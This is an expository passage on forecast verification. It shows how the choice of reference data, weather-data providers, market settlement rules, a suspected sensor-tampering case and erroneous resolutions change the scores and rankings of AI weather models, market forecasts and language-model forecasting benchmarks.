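A score for record-breaking weather uses reference data to set the record, to decide whether a new value broke it, and to measure the forecast's error. Van Velthoven and colleagues recommend reporting the choice of data set for each step separately, because an evaluator can use a different one each time.

Zhang and colleagues defined the record for each grid cell and calendar month as the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017. They also used ERA5 to select the events, finding 162,751 cases in 2020 where a land grid cell outside Antarctica was hotter than its record. To calculate errors, however, they compared the AI models with ERA5 and HRES with HRES-fc0, following the convention of scoring each forecast against its own analysis.

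They recognised that this complicates the comparison, so they ran a second test with versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that start from ECMWF's operational analysis, and used HRES-fc0 both to select the events and to measure every model's error. HRES won again, even though GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned this version on HRES-fc0 data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. The second test is better evidence than the first because all models have the same target, but that target is HRES's own starting field, which may favour HRES.

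### Why small offsets matter most in the tail

Suppose temperatures at some place follow a Gaussian distribution around the monthly normal, with a standard deviation of 3 K. A calendar month has nearly 1,200 days in 39 years, so a given day has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of exceeding the record. That puts the record 3.14 standard deviations, or 9.4 K, above normal. Now suppose HRES-fc0 runs 0.5 K warmer than ERA5 there. Scoring against HRES-fc0 instead of ERA5 adds only 0.25 K² to the mean squared error of a forecast with no bias against ERA5. The share of days above ERA5's 90th percentile rises from 10% to 13%, but the number of days above the record rises by about 75%. In a tropical climate with a standard deviation of 1 K, the same offset makes record days about five times as common.

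Random differences between the two data sets also matter more in the tail. If the data sets agree on average but typically differ by about 1 K on a given day, about three quarters of the days above the 90th percentile in one are also above it in the other at the first location. For record-breaking days, the share is about 60%.

The real data sets agree less than that. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, counted record heat over land in 2022, with a separate record for each grid cell, month and hour of the day. ERA5 has 622,799 of these records and HRES-fc0 has 795,818, but only 317,268 are in both. That is 51% of ERA5's records and 40% of HRES-fc0's. At the 90th percentile, the shares are 65% and 75%. Many of the unmatched records, however, fall on similar days and in nearby grid cells.

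Both data sets are compared with ERA5's records because HRES-fc0 has no comparable archive of past decades. A "record" in HRES-fc0 is therefore a value that exceeds ERA5's past maximum, and any lasting offset between the two products makes records easier or harder to break. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that over tropical oceans, the monthly maxima in HRES-fc0 are warmer than ERA5's by about one standard deviation of the yearly maxima, so HRES-fc0 shows record heat almost every month over the tropical Atlantic. Over tropical land, its maxima are about one standard deviation cooler, and the 2022 heatwaves in India, Pakistan and the Yangtze basin, which are clear in ERA5, look weak in HRES-fc0.

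The two October studies differ on which data set has more land heat records. Wessel and colleagues found more in HRES-fc0, but Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 3,514 in HRES-fc0 and 5,129 in ERA5 for the same year. The difference in grids is one likely reason. Wessel and colleagues used a 0.25° grid, on which HRES-fc0 has many extra exceedances along coasts and in mountains. Van Velthoven and colleagues averaged everything to 1.5°, which smooths out these local differences. They also left out Antarctica, used records up to 2021 instead of 2017, and did not set separate records for each hour.

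### The 2020 benchmark with the references varied

Van Velthoven and colleagues also reran the comparison by Zhang and colleagues for 2020 while changing one reference at a time. They kept ERA5's records throughout, and used ERA5 and HRES-fc0 in turn to select the events and to measure the errors. The root mean squared errors for record heat two days ahead, in K, were:

| Model | Events from ERA5, errors from ERA5 | Events from ERA5, errors from HRES-fc0 | Events from HRES-fc0, errors from ERA5 | Events from HRES-fc0, errors from HRES-fc0 |
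|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.66 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 1.80 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.85 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.90 |

Every AI model beats HRES when errors are measured against ERA5, but HRES beats every AI model when they are measured against HRES-fc0. This holds whichever data set is used to select the record-breaking events. For events selected with ERA5, GraphCast's error is nearly the same against both references, so the reversal comes almost entirely from HRES, whose error falls from 2.27 K against ERA5 to 0.87 K against HRES-fc0.

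In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues measured the AI models' errors as in the first column of numbers and HRES's as in the second. On this coarser grid, that would give HRES an error of 0.87 K and the AI models errors of 1.42 to 1.48 K. Scoring them all against ERA5 would have given HRES an error 60% larger than GraphCast's.

The table also shows that all four models have smaller errors against either data set when the records come from the other one. For example, the error of HRES against HRES-fc0 is 1.16 K on HRES-fc0's records but 0.87 K on ERA5's. This is probably because a data set's records include many moments when its values were too high, and the other data set does not fully share that error. In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, this effect helped HRES but not the AI models.

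The heat reversal does not depend on selecting cases by their outcome. Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at the 1,716 cases where GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record, whether or not one occurred. GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (1.07 K versus 1.31 K), while HRES had the smaller error against HRES-fc0 (0.90 K versus 1.09 K). Zhang and colleagues had run a similar check on the operational GraphCast with HRES-fc0 as the reference, and HRES did better, as one would expect from that choice of reference.

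Changing the reference can reverse which model has the smaller error, but not which model forecasts higher temperatures. For example, if one model is on average 0.1 K below ERA5 on the selected cases and another is 0.9 K below, the first has the smaller bias. If HRES-fc0 is 1 K cooler than ERA5 in these cases, the models are 0.9 K and 0.1 K above HRES-fc0, so the second has the smaller bias against that reference. The first model's forecasts are still 0.8 K warmer on average.

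The rerun is not an exact replication because it used a 1.5° grid instead of 0.25°, defined records using data up to 2019, and used only the values at 00 and 12 UTC. These differences could change the size of the errors, although Zhang and colleagues' own test against HRES-fc0 has the same winner as the matching column of the table.

### Too few records, and the different result for wind

Zhang and colleagues also found that AI models forecast too few records. Whether a model's count is too low depends on the verification reference, though the count itself does not. For heat records two days ahead in 2020 on the 1.5° grid, HRES forecast 5,489, Pangu-Weather 4,728, FuXi 4,616 and GraphCast 3,888. ERA5 contains 7,754 heat records, so all four models forecast too few. HRES-fc0 contains 4,102, so only GraphCast forecast too few against that reference.

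The AI models forecast too few wind records under both references. They forecast between 1,096 and 1,344, while ERA5 contains 2,676 and HRES-fc0 contains 5,096. HRES forecast 4,438.

HRES also has the smallest errors on observed wind records under all four combinations of references. With ERA5 for both events and errors, its root mean squared error is 1.35 metres per second, against 1.50 to 1.60 for the AI models. With HRES-fc0 for both, it is 1.01, against 1.48 to 1.60. HRES is also ahead at five and ten days. The claim by Zhang and colleagues therefore holds up much better under a change of reference for wind than for temperature.

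HRES's lead on wind depends on how the evaluator selects the cases. When an AI model and HRES both forecast a wind record, the AI model has the smaller error against ERA5, and the results against HRES-fc0 are mixed. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that these AI models forecast winds that are too weak when record winds occur. A model trained on squared error tends to do this because it forecasts the average of several possible outcomes, and the strongest gusts of each outcome fall in different places. The growth of the errors with the size of the record is weak evidence of a cap, because it would occur even with a perfect forecast of the average. Selecting higher outcomes leaves out more of the lower ones that the average includes.

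### AI ensembles in 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared the IFS ensemble with two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, which they call WeatherGen. All three start from ECMWF's operational analysis and predict near-surface temperature over land at lead times from 12 hours to five days. A fourth forecast came from EMOS (ensemble model output statistics), a standard post-processing method that turns the IFS ensemble into a Gaussian distribution with a corrected mean and spread.

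Scored against HRES-fc0 at a 72-hour lead time, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 24% over the IFS ensemble for record heat, WeatherGen had 21% and EMOS had 14%. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, and 9 to 17% were hotter than every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble.

The 90% confidence interval for WeatherNext 2's skill was 23 to 26%, but this accounts only for the limited sample of weather in 2022. Against ERA5, both AI models had worse Brier scores for records than the IFS at 72 hours. Most of their disadvantage came from records that occur only in HRES-fc0. The AI models gave these records much higher probabilities than the IFS did, which counts as success when scored against HRES-fc0 but as false alarms against ERA5. They lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas, where the two data sets differ strongly.

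The loss also depends on the time of day. All the forecasts started at 00 UTC, so over most land areas the 72-hour forecasts are for night and the 84-hour forecasts are for day. At 84 hours, the AI models still had better Brier scores than the IFS when scored against ERA5.

An older version of GenCast had the opposite result. It was trained on ERA5 and initialized from it, with no fine-tuning on HRES-fc0. In a test on 2020, it clearly beat the IFS ensemble on records when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0. The two cases involve different years and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training data. But both fit the explanation that a model reproduces the local temperature patterns of the analysis it was trained on and scores better when the reference has the same patterns.

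Wessel and colleagues consider HRES-fc0 the more reliable of the two. Its grid spacing is about 9 km, compared with about 31 km for ERA5 (one passage of their paper swaps the figures), and it comes from a newer version of the IFS that uses more observations. These are good reasons to expect it to be closer to the truth in mountains, but it is not a neutral reference, because the developers of both operational AI models fine-tuned them on HRES-fc0.

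Weather stations provide a better check, because no model in the test learned from them directly. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and defined each station's records from its own readings from 1979 to 2017. They also used station readings to select the events and measure the errors, so a fixed offset between two products could not create false records. WeatherNext 2 had a Brier skill of 10% over the IFS at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen had 7% and 16%. The analysis used to start the forecasts includes station reports, but all the models start from that same analysis.

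Scoring against stations supports the ranking obtained with HRES-fc0, but the skill at 72 hours is less than half as high. Part of the drop probably comes from the mismatch between stations and grid cells, which would also explain why every ensemble missed many more records at stations. Between 50 and 52% of the station records were hotter than all members of the AI ensembles, and 62 to 63% were hotter than all members of the IFS ensemble.

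### What the error-corrected scores add

Wessel and colleagues then used the corrected Brier score described earlier, which adjusts for false and missed events in the reference. They scored the forecasts against HRES-fc0 while treating ERA5 as the truth, then did the reverse. In the uncorrected scores at 72 hours, the AI models beat the IFS against HRES-fc0 but did worse than it against ERA5 at the highest thresholds. After correction, the AI models beat the IFS under both references.

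This result is weaker than it looks. With ERA5 as the truth, the corrected score only estimates the ordinary Brier score against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues also computed the ordinary score directly, and the IFS scored better on it at the highest thresholds. Where the two scores disagree, the correction is probably at fault.

The probable cause is the pooling of error rates within each bin of forecast probability. Record forecasts are mostly very low probabilities, so nearly all cases fall in the lowest bin, from 0 to 10%. If a model gives 8% to cases where only HRES-fc0 shows a record and 0.1% elsewhere, the correction treats both groups alike. The model keeps the credit for matching HRES-fc0, although these forecasts are false alarms if ERA5 is the truth. The correction even enlarges the credit, because it divides by 1 − r0 − r1, which is only about one half for records overall. (About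 half of ERA5's records are missing from HRES-fc0.)

Wessel and colleagues call the exercise a complementary line of evidence. It supports the AI models if HRES-fc0 is the truth, but the ordinary scores against HRES-fc0 already showed this. The station results are much stronger support because they add new data.

### Ordinary averages change too

Wessel and colleagues conclude that the choice of reference matters considerably more for extremes than for average performance, and their results for the two operational AI models support this. Against HRES-fc0, the models' CRPS over all temperatures was 17 to 25% better than that of the IFS at 72 hours. Against ERA5, their lead was much smaller but disappeared only at high thresholds.

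Van Velthoven and colleagues found a much larger effect on scores averaged over all land temperatures, not just records. They compared the IFS ensemble with WeatherNext 2 and three AI ensembles trained on ERA5 and started from it: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. Against ERA5, all four had a better temperature CRPS than the IFS ensemble. Against HRES-fc0 at 48 hours, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was still 31% better than the IFS ensemble's, but ArchesWeatherGen's was 58% worse, U-Cast's 43% worse and GenCast-mini's 61% worse.

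The two conclusions differ largely because of the choice of models. Wessel and colleagues drew theirs mainly from models that start from the same operational analysis as the IFS. A model trained on ERA5 carries ERA5's offsets into every forecast, including those for ordinary days, and scoring against HRES-fc0 penalises them all.

Results in the appendix by Wessel and colleagues show that an ordinary average score can also be sensitive to the reference. EMOS, a simple statistical correction of the IFS, improved the IFS's CRPS by 14% against HRES-fc0 at 72 hours when trained on HRES-fc0, but was no better than the raw IFS against ERA5. When trained on ERA5 instead, EMOS beat both operational AI models, two of the best AI ensembles, against ERA5 because it had learned that reference's offsets.

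For heat records, the three ERA5-trained ensembles in the study by Van Velthoven and colleagues also generally scored worse than the IFS against HRES-fc0, but they did better as the threshold moved further above the old record. The score was the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the CRPS above the threshold. Against ERA5 at 48 hours, the four AI ensembles were 18 to 34% better than the IFS with the threshold at the old record, and 55 to 62% better with the threshold two standard deviations of the yearly maxima above it.

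The advantage at the deeper threshold is less certain than its size suggests. Only 28 cases in ERA5 exceeded it, and neighbouring grid cells can belong to the same heatwave. The IFS ensemble also forecast such events about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the records come from ERA5, so the IFS may be penalised for having a different model climate. Scoring against HRES-fc0 does not test this because it still uses the ERA5 records.

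The two studies also differ on WeatherNext 2. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it beat the IFS on heat records against ERA5 at every lead time from two to ten days, on both the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS. Wessel and colleagues found that it lost to the IFS on the Brier score at 72 hours. The coarse grid probably explains part of the difference, since it removes much of the mountain detail that counted as false alarms. Van Velthoven and colleagues also combined night and day forecasts at each lead time, whereas Wessel and colleagues found the loss at night.

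### When the reference stays the same

Even with a fixed reference, the dispute remains because the result also depends on the score. In their October study, Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, compared HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora for 2022. All four started from the same analysis fields, which also served as the common reference.

HRES generally had the smallest squared error on observed records, as Zhang and colleagues had found, but that measure excludes false alarms. HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, and 65% of its forecast records were false alarms. Aurora forecast 62% fewer than occurred, and only 29% of its forecast records were false alarms. HRES missed 47% of the heat records that occurred, and Aurora missed 73%.

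Biegert and colleagues also used a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers all cases but counts only the part of the error above the record. On this measure, HRES scored considerably worse than every AI model at longer lead times. This measure is not neutral either, because it can penalise a false alarm more than a missed record of the same size. If the old record is 40 °C, the penalty is 3 K² for forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C is observed, but only 1 K² for forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C is observed. A health service that fears missed heatwaves more than false alarms would want the opposite weighting. The measure also suits models trained on squared error.

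With the potential CRPS, which recalibrates each model's forecasts to the reference before scoring them, HRES did best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the AI models. The recalibration removes fixed offsets, which may be why the choice of reference mattered less in the June study by Biegert and colleagues. The score therefore measures how much information a forecast contains, not whether its temperatures are right. The raw forecasts still include HRES's false alarms and Aurora's missed records.

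## One station, several published values: disagreement between data providers

Two publications can give different highs for the same airport and day even though both rely on the same thermometer. The difference comes from processing: how each provider averages and rounds the readings, and which ones it includes. Let x be the true temperature, e the thermometer's error, and p₁ and p₂ the changes that two providers introduce. The published values are

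y₁ = x + e + p₁

y₂ = x + e + p₂

and they differ by p₁ − p₂. The thermometer's error cancels, so two providers can agree exactly and both be wrong. They can also disagree when the thermometer is perfect.

### From the thermometer to the daily high

At most large US airports, the temperature comes from a network of automatic stations that the National Weather Service runs with the Federal Aviation Administration and the military. NOAA's *Automated Surface Observing System (ASOS) User's Guide* (1998) describes how the stations process their readings. A station takes about six temperature samples a minute and averages them. Every minute, it averages the latest five one-minute averages if at least four are valid. It rounds the five-minute average to a whole degree Fahrenheit, with halves going up, and converts the result to the nearest 0.1 °C. The day's official high is the highest of these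 rounded five-minute averages.

Five-minute averaging keeps very short bursts of heat from setting the high. If hot exhaust raises the reading by 5 °F for one minute, the average rises by only 1 °F.

Three products that use these values are easy to find online. The daily climate report is the Weather Service's official summary for a station. The hourly aviation reports, called METARs, give pilots the current conditions. The time-series viewer, a Weather Service web page, shows recent readings, usually at five-minute intervals, and people often use it to follow the temperature during the day.

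### One afternoon with highs of 86, 87 and 88 °F

Brown (2026), in *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values*, used synthetic data to show how the three products can each give a different high for the same afternoon. He wrote for customers of a broker that offers contracts on daily temperatures. In his example, the five-minute average rounds to 87 °F for about half an hour and is lower the rest of the day.

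| Product | Which values it uses | High |
|---|---|---|
| Daily climate report | Highest five-minute average of the day | 87 °F |
| Hourly aviation reports | One value an hour, at about 52 minutes past | 86 °F |
| Time-series viewer | A value every five minutes, passed through whole degrees Celsius | 88 °F |

The hourly reports miss the 87 °F peak because it falls between two of them. The viewer includes the peak but shows it as 88 °F. The automatic feed converts 87 °F to 30.6 °C and sends it as 31 °C, which the viewer converts back to 87.8 °F and rounds to 88. A true 88 °F is 31.1 °C, which the feed also sends as 31 °C, so viewer users cannot tell the two apart.

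The same arithmetic for the nine whole degrees from 86 to 94 °F gives displayed values of 86, 88, 88, 90, 90, 91, 91, 93 and 93. Four of the nine are wrong by one degree, two too high and two too low, and the pattern repeats every 9 °F. The viewer can never show 87, 89, 92 or 94 °F. Only one value in each cycle, such as 77, 86 or 95 °F, is unambiguous, because it converts exactly to a whole degree Celsius.

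The hourly reports avoid this rounding problem if the reader uses the remarks at the end, which give the temperature to 0.1 °C. There, 87 °F appears as 30.6 °C, which converts back to 87.1 °F and rounds to 87. Their errors come from sampling and can only make the daily high too low, because the highest of 24 readings cannot exceed the highest of all the readings they were drawn from.

NOAA's guide confirms the averaging, the first rounding to whole degrees Fahrenheit and the 0.1 °C remarks. *Wagering on ASOS Temperatures* (Herzmann, 2024) independently confirms the Celsius problem. Herzmann runs data services at the Iowa Environmental Mesonet, a weather archive, and wrote the note after bettors sent him many questions. He had found the problem in 2016 and had blanked the temperatures in his own five-minute data to avoid misleading people.

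Herzmann describes the official highs as two-minute averages, but the guide gives five minutes. Five minutes is better supported, since Brown also gives that figure and the guide uses two-minute averages for wind. A shorter averaging period would make the official high slightly higher on gusty, sunny days.

The aviation reports also carry the highest temperature of the past six hours, and Herzmann lists it among the few figures that keep the official whole-degree value. A provider that uses this figure will usually match the climate report, while one that uses only the hourly temperatures will sometimes report too low a high. An anonymous trader commenting on Brown's article claimed, from impression rather than measurement, that Weather Underground, a popular weather website, makes this mistake and misses the high about half the time, usually by one degree.

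### What one degree does to a 2 °F bracket

Prediction markets usually divide a day's possible high temperatures into ranges. Kalshi, a US exchange, uses ranges such as 82–83 °F, with an open-ended range at each end, and the contract for the range that contains the high pays $1 (Crosier, 2026, *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*).

If the ladder has brackets of 86–87 and 88–89 °F, the climate report and the hourly reports in Brown's example both put the high in the first bracket, and the viewer puts it in the second. If the brackets are 85–86 and 87–88 °F instead, the hourly reports put the high in the first bracket, and the climate report and the viewer put it in the second. The readings are the same in both cases, so the bracket edges determine which disagreement affects the outcome.

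Suppose a provider always reads 1 °F lower than the official report. In the 86–87 °F bracket, an official high of 86 becomes 85 and falls in the bracket below, while 87 becomes 86 and stays in the same bracket. If the two highs are equally likely, using the provider's readings changes the winning bracket on half of days. More generally, if each degree in a bracket is equally likely, a difference of d degrees changes the winner on a share d/w of days for brackets w degrees wide, up to 100%. With two-degree brackets, a provider that reads 1 °F lower on only one day in five changes the winner on one day in ten. For a contract on a single whole degree, every one-degree difference changes the outcome.

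The share of contracts on which two providers agree understates the problem. On a six-bracket ladder, a changed winner switches one contract from yes to no and its neighbour from no to yes. If this happens on half of days, the providers still agree on five sixths of all contracts, but half of the yes outcomes are wrong. Using the error rates introduced earlier for yes-or-no events, r1 is 0.5 and r0 is 0.1.

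Switching data providers can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose forecaster A gives 70% to the bracket that contains the official high, 20% to the one below and 10% to the one above, while forecaster B gives them 45%, 45% and 10%. Summed over all brackets, the Brier score against the official report is 0.14 for A and 0.515 for B. If another provider's value falls in the lower bracket, A scores 1.14 and B still scores 0.515. If this happens on half the days, A averages 0.64, which is worse than B's 0.515.

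The same one-degree shift has little effect on the error of a temperature forecast. Crosier calculated an average expected high from Kalshi's prices, which had a root mean squared error of 2.44 °F at the end of the first hour of trading. A reference that was always 1 °F lower would raise this to about 2.64 °F if the forecast were unbiased.

Instrument error also matters, but no choice of provider removes it. All three products in Brown's example would contain the same error. The guide allows the thermometer a root mean squared error of 0.9 °F over the normal range of temperatures. If the errors were Gaussian and at this limit, a perfect thermometer would put the high in a different 2 °F bracket on about 35% of days.

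### Day boundaries, revisions, gaps and neighbouring stations

Providers can also differ on when a day begins. Kalshi's help page *Weather Markets* explains that the climate report uses local standard time all year, so during daylight saving time its day runs from 1:00 a.m. to 12:59 a.m. the next morning. Suppose the high in New York on 8 June is 72 °F by midnight, but the temperature reaches 74 °F at 12:30 a.m. The climate report gives 8 June a high of 74 °F, while a provider that uses clock time gives it 72 °F and counts the 74 °F towards 9 June. If the temperature then stays below 74 °F for the rest of 9 June, the two sources disagree on both days.

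Even the station's own summaries can differ slightly. The midnight aviation report includes the day's maximum and minimum, but the station usually sends it before 23:59, so it can miss the last minutes of the day, which the daily summary covers.

Herzmann found a similar problem with questions about the temperature at an exact hour. Stations take the hourly reading between 50 and 59 minutes past the hour, and websites label it with the next full hour. In active weather, a station may issue a special report a few minutes earlier and skip the regular one, so a one-degree change between the special report and the usual reading time can go unreported.

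Published values can also change after their first release. An observer can replace a missing or clearly wrong temperature, and the station then uses the edited figure in its daily and monthly summaries. The climate report is sometimes checked manually too. Kalshi's *NHIGH*, which sets the terms of its New York contract, excludes any revision made after the contract expires. According to Kalshi's help page, settlement may be delayed if the reported high conflicts with the six-hour or 24-hour highs in the aviation reports, or if the final report gives a lower high than a preliminary one. An evaluator who downloads the Weather Service's archive months later can therefore find a high that differs from the one that decided the contract.

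Under the guide's rules for missing readings, a station with fewer than four valid one-minute values out of five repeats its most recent five-minute average for up to 15 minutes, then reports no temperature. If a longer outage covers the hottest part of the afternoon, the station's high is too low. A provider that fills the gap from neighbouring stations might publish a higher and possibly more accurate figure.

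A city can have several official stations. Kalshi's New York contract has used Central Park. Polymarket, a rival exchange, used LaGuardia Airport, according to the rules in Accrue's *Highest temperature in NYC on November 17?* (2025). In Chicago, Kalshi's *CHIHIGH* specifies Midway Airport for the daily high, while the help page gives O'Hare as the example for hourly contracts. These are examples of the station mismatch described earlier, not provider disagreement, because the thermometers are in different places. But if a data set records only the question "Highest temperature in New York City?" and omits the station, its outcomes can look contradictory.

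Even a single web page may show more than one figure. Orrery's *The market moved* quotes the Polymarket rules for a New York contract in August 2026, which specify the "Daily Observations" table on Weather Underground's page and exclude another figure displayed there.

### April 2026: suspected tampering at the Paris sensor

In April 2026, Polymarket used readings from the Météo-France station at Charles de Gaulle airport to settle its contracts on the daily high in Paris. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that the temperature there jumped to 22 °C on the evening of 6 April, after an afternoon at around 18 °C. One bettor won $14,000.

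The recorded temperature jumped again on 15 April. It had peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and was falling when it rose from 16.9 to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes, while the humidity dropped abruptly. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, with each day's total more than double the usual amount for Paris that month.

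NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes one account that staked $119 on the second day and made a $21,398 profit. The owner later deleted the account. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area had recorded the spike.

Météo-France inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. Polymarket moved its Paris contracts to Le Bourget airport on 19 April. Online forum users suggested that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer, but investigators have not confirmed any cause. Météo-France said in Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026) that the case was with police and prosecutors and still under investigation at the end of August.

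Comparing providers would not have revealed this problem, because every provider that relayed the station's readings would have published the same false high. A simple automatic check could also have missed it. The American stations, for example, discard a one-minute temperature if it differs by more than 10 °F from a valid one in the previous two minutes. The Paris rise of 9 °F over 12 minutes would have passed that check.

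The two false highs were about 4 K and 3 K too warm. In a benchmark of Paris temperature forecasts for April, they would add roughly 0.85 K² to the monthly mean squared error of a forecaster who was exactly right every day. That is close to the mean squared error of Kalshi's market forecasts for US cities on the morning of the forecast day, about 1.1 K² by Crosier's figures. The errors also favour warm forecasts. If one forecaster is always 1 K warmer than another, the two readings improve its score relative to the other by almost 0.5 K².

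The false reading distorts a yes-or-no score more. A $119 stake that returns a profit of $21,398 implies an average price of about 0.6 cents per dollar of payout. A forecaster who gave the outcome the same 0.6% probability would have a Brier score of almost 0 if the answer were no, but 0.99 with the false reading. If someone did heat the sensor to win the bet, the error was not random, because a tamperer earns most by producing an outcome that the market considers nearly impossible. A false reading also hurts a good forecaster's score most on such outcomes, so correcting the score with a pooled error rate would not help much.

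Excluding the two days would correct the April scores, but a series labelled "Paris daily high" that spans 19 April would still combine readings from two stations because of the move to Le Bourget.

### August 2026: Kalshi replaces the Weather Service

Kalshi's markets on daily high temperatures used to settle on the Weather Service's climate report. The rules for 8 June 2026, reproduced in Solflare's *Highest temperature in NYC on Jun 8, 2026?* (2026), name that report as the official source for Central Park. In August Kalshi replaced it with data from The Weather Company, which runs weather.com and The Weather Channel's app.

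The notes on New York's daily-high market listed 14 August as the first day under the new source, according to Gizmodo's *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*. Crosier, who studied daily highs in seven cities, ended his sample on 12 August so that every contract in it would settle on the Weather Service's report. The two companies announced their partnership on 27 August.

Kalshi's undated help page still lists the Weather Service as the source for daily highs and lows, and The Weather Company only for hourly temperatures. The page is probably out of date for the highs, because the market's own notes and Crosier both describe a change of source in mid-August. It is less clear whether the source for the daily lows changed at the same time.

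The new source differs in method as well as publisher. According to Claims Journal, The Weather Company screens out implausible values by comparing readings with nearby stations and with a weather model's analysis, and it takes in data from more than 400,000 personal weather stations as well as government ones. The company said in its announcement that each value has a documented method, whether it comes from one official station or several sources.

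This screening might have caught the Paris spike, since the neighbouring stations did not show it. But a correct reading can also differ from the neighbouring stations and the model, for example when a sea breeze reaches one airport and not the next. Removing such readings would favour forecasts based on a similar model, as filtering station data with ERA5 does.

The effect of the change on a benchmark depends on how often the two sources disagree. Suppose the new source reads 1 °F lower on one day in five, which changes the winning bracket on one day in ten. A statistical model trained on years of climate reports would keep predicting the old source and lose accuracy. Traders can read the new rule and adjust their prices, so the market's lead over the model would grow even though neither had become better at forecasting the weather.

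Scoring the same days against both sources would isolate this effect. Comparing scores from before and after August would not, because the season changes too. Crosier found that the market's error was 10 to 16% lower than the best public forecast's from November to June, but only 1 to 4% lower from July to October. A rise in the market's lead in November 2026 could therefore come from the weather, the new source or both.

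The provider's method will matter even more for smaller areas. CDC Gaming's *Kalshi goes hyperlocal with on-demand weather and concert cancellation trades* (2026) reported on 30 November that Kalshi was starting to let users request weather contracts for areas as small as a square kilometre. Very few areas that small contain an official station, so most outcomes would have to be estimated, and two competent providers could publish different estimates.

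### May 2026: wrong outcomes from correct data

On 17 May 2026, Polymarket resolved several temperature contracts wrongly even though the published temperatures were apparently right. *All Polymarket temperature markets have disappeared* (Autodidacts, 2026), a blog post that reconstructs the events from traders' messages, gives Miami as an example. Weather Underground showed a high of 87 °F at the airport, but the 86–87 °F contract resolved as no. In Mexico City the wrong bracket won, and a trader who had bought it at about one cent turned roughly $50 into $5,000. Traders also mentioned Seoul and Hong Kong.

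Polymarket then archived its temperature markets for 17 to 22 May, and traders' positions disappeared from their accounts. On 18 May a staff member promised refunds and blamed a "misconfiguration" that had mostly affected weather markets, along with a couple of markets on tweets. Some traders suspected that someone had exploited a fault, but the Mexico City bettor may have noticed something odd or been lucky. One message complained that the Miami contract had resolved far too early. Early resolution could produce this kind of error, since a high recorded before the hottest part of the day is usually too low, but the staff member's statement did not explain what had gone wrong.

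Refunds compensate traders but do not correct a benchmark that has already downloaded the outcomes. Scored against the erroneous Mexico City outcome, a forecaster who gave the wrong bracket 1% would have a Brier score of 0.98, and one who gave it 10% would have 0.81. In a set of 100 contracts, that single error gives the second forecaster a 0.0017 advantage in mean score.

The damage is greater with the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the recorded outcome. The forecaster who said 1% gets 4.6 and the one who said 10% gets 2.3, so over 100 contracts this one wrong outcome contributes 0.023 to the difference between their averages. AI agents that trade on these contracts would be scored on the same faulty outcomes.

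A benchmark built after the markets were archived might have no outcomes for those days. Losing six days at random would only make the scores slightly noisier. But if the benchmark's builder dropped only the contracts that traders had complained about, unnoticed errors would remain, probably in cities with little trading.

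## Language models and markets: how a question's resolution source enters the score

An evaluator who tests language models on future events needs hundreds of yes-or-no answers. Some questions specify a statistical series that decides them, a prediction market settles others, and for the rest a second language model searches the web for what happened. All three methods introduce errors into the Brier score.

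### Questions built on a data series

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that puts 1,000 questions to language models every two weeks, before anyone can know the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says the system takes in new questions and outcomes every night. Four of the original nine sources are prediction markets or forecasting sites. The other five are data sets: ACLED, which records political violence and protests; the economic database FRED; Yahoo Finance; Wikipedia; and DBnomics, which republishes official statistics. The system aims to draw equally from each source, so DBnomics, with 52 questions in the bank compared with ACLED's 3,220, has far more influence on the score than its size suggests.

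The weather questions come through DBnomics. One example asks whether the daily average temperature at the Météo-France station in Abbeville will be higher on a future date than on the day forecasts are due. The answer compares two readings from the same station, so a thermometer that always reads half a degree too warm doesn't affect it. Random errors matter more than usual, because the difference between two readings has twice the error variance of one. Each question covers eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, all compared with the same starting value. If that value is too high, all eight answers are more likely to be no.

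Half of the 1,000 questions combine two others and ask for the probability of each of the four combinations of yes and no. If 2% of the component answers are wrong, independently of each other, about 4% of the pairs contain a mistake. A mistake in one component changes the recorded outcome of two of the four combinations.

ForecastBench scores market questions that are still open against the previous day's crowd forecast, since they have no outcome yet. Suppose the crowd says 60% and does not move. A model that says 60% scores 0 and a model that says 80% scores 0.04. If the event then happens, their final scores are 0.16 and 0.04. Karger and colleagues justify the interim score by noting that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the deadline approaches. That is reasonable for an average over many questions, but a model gets the best interim score by predicting the crowd forecast, and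 some of the systems they tested received that forecast as an input.

### Questions that a market settles

The simplest way to get outcomes from a market is to copy its settlements. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, did this for 300 Kalshi questions, arguing that the exchange's binding rules give an unambiguous ground truth. The rules specify which publication decides the outcome, but that publication can be wrong.

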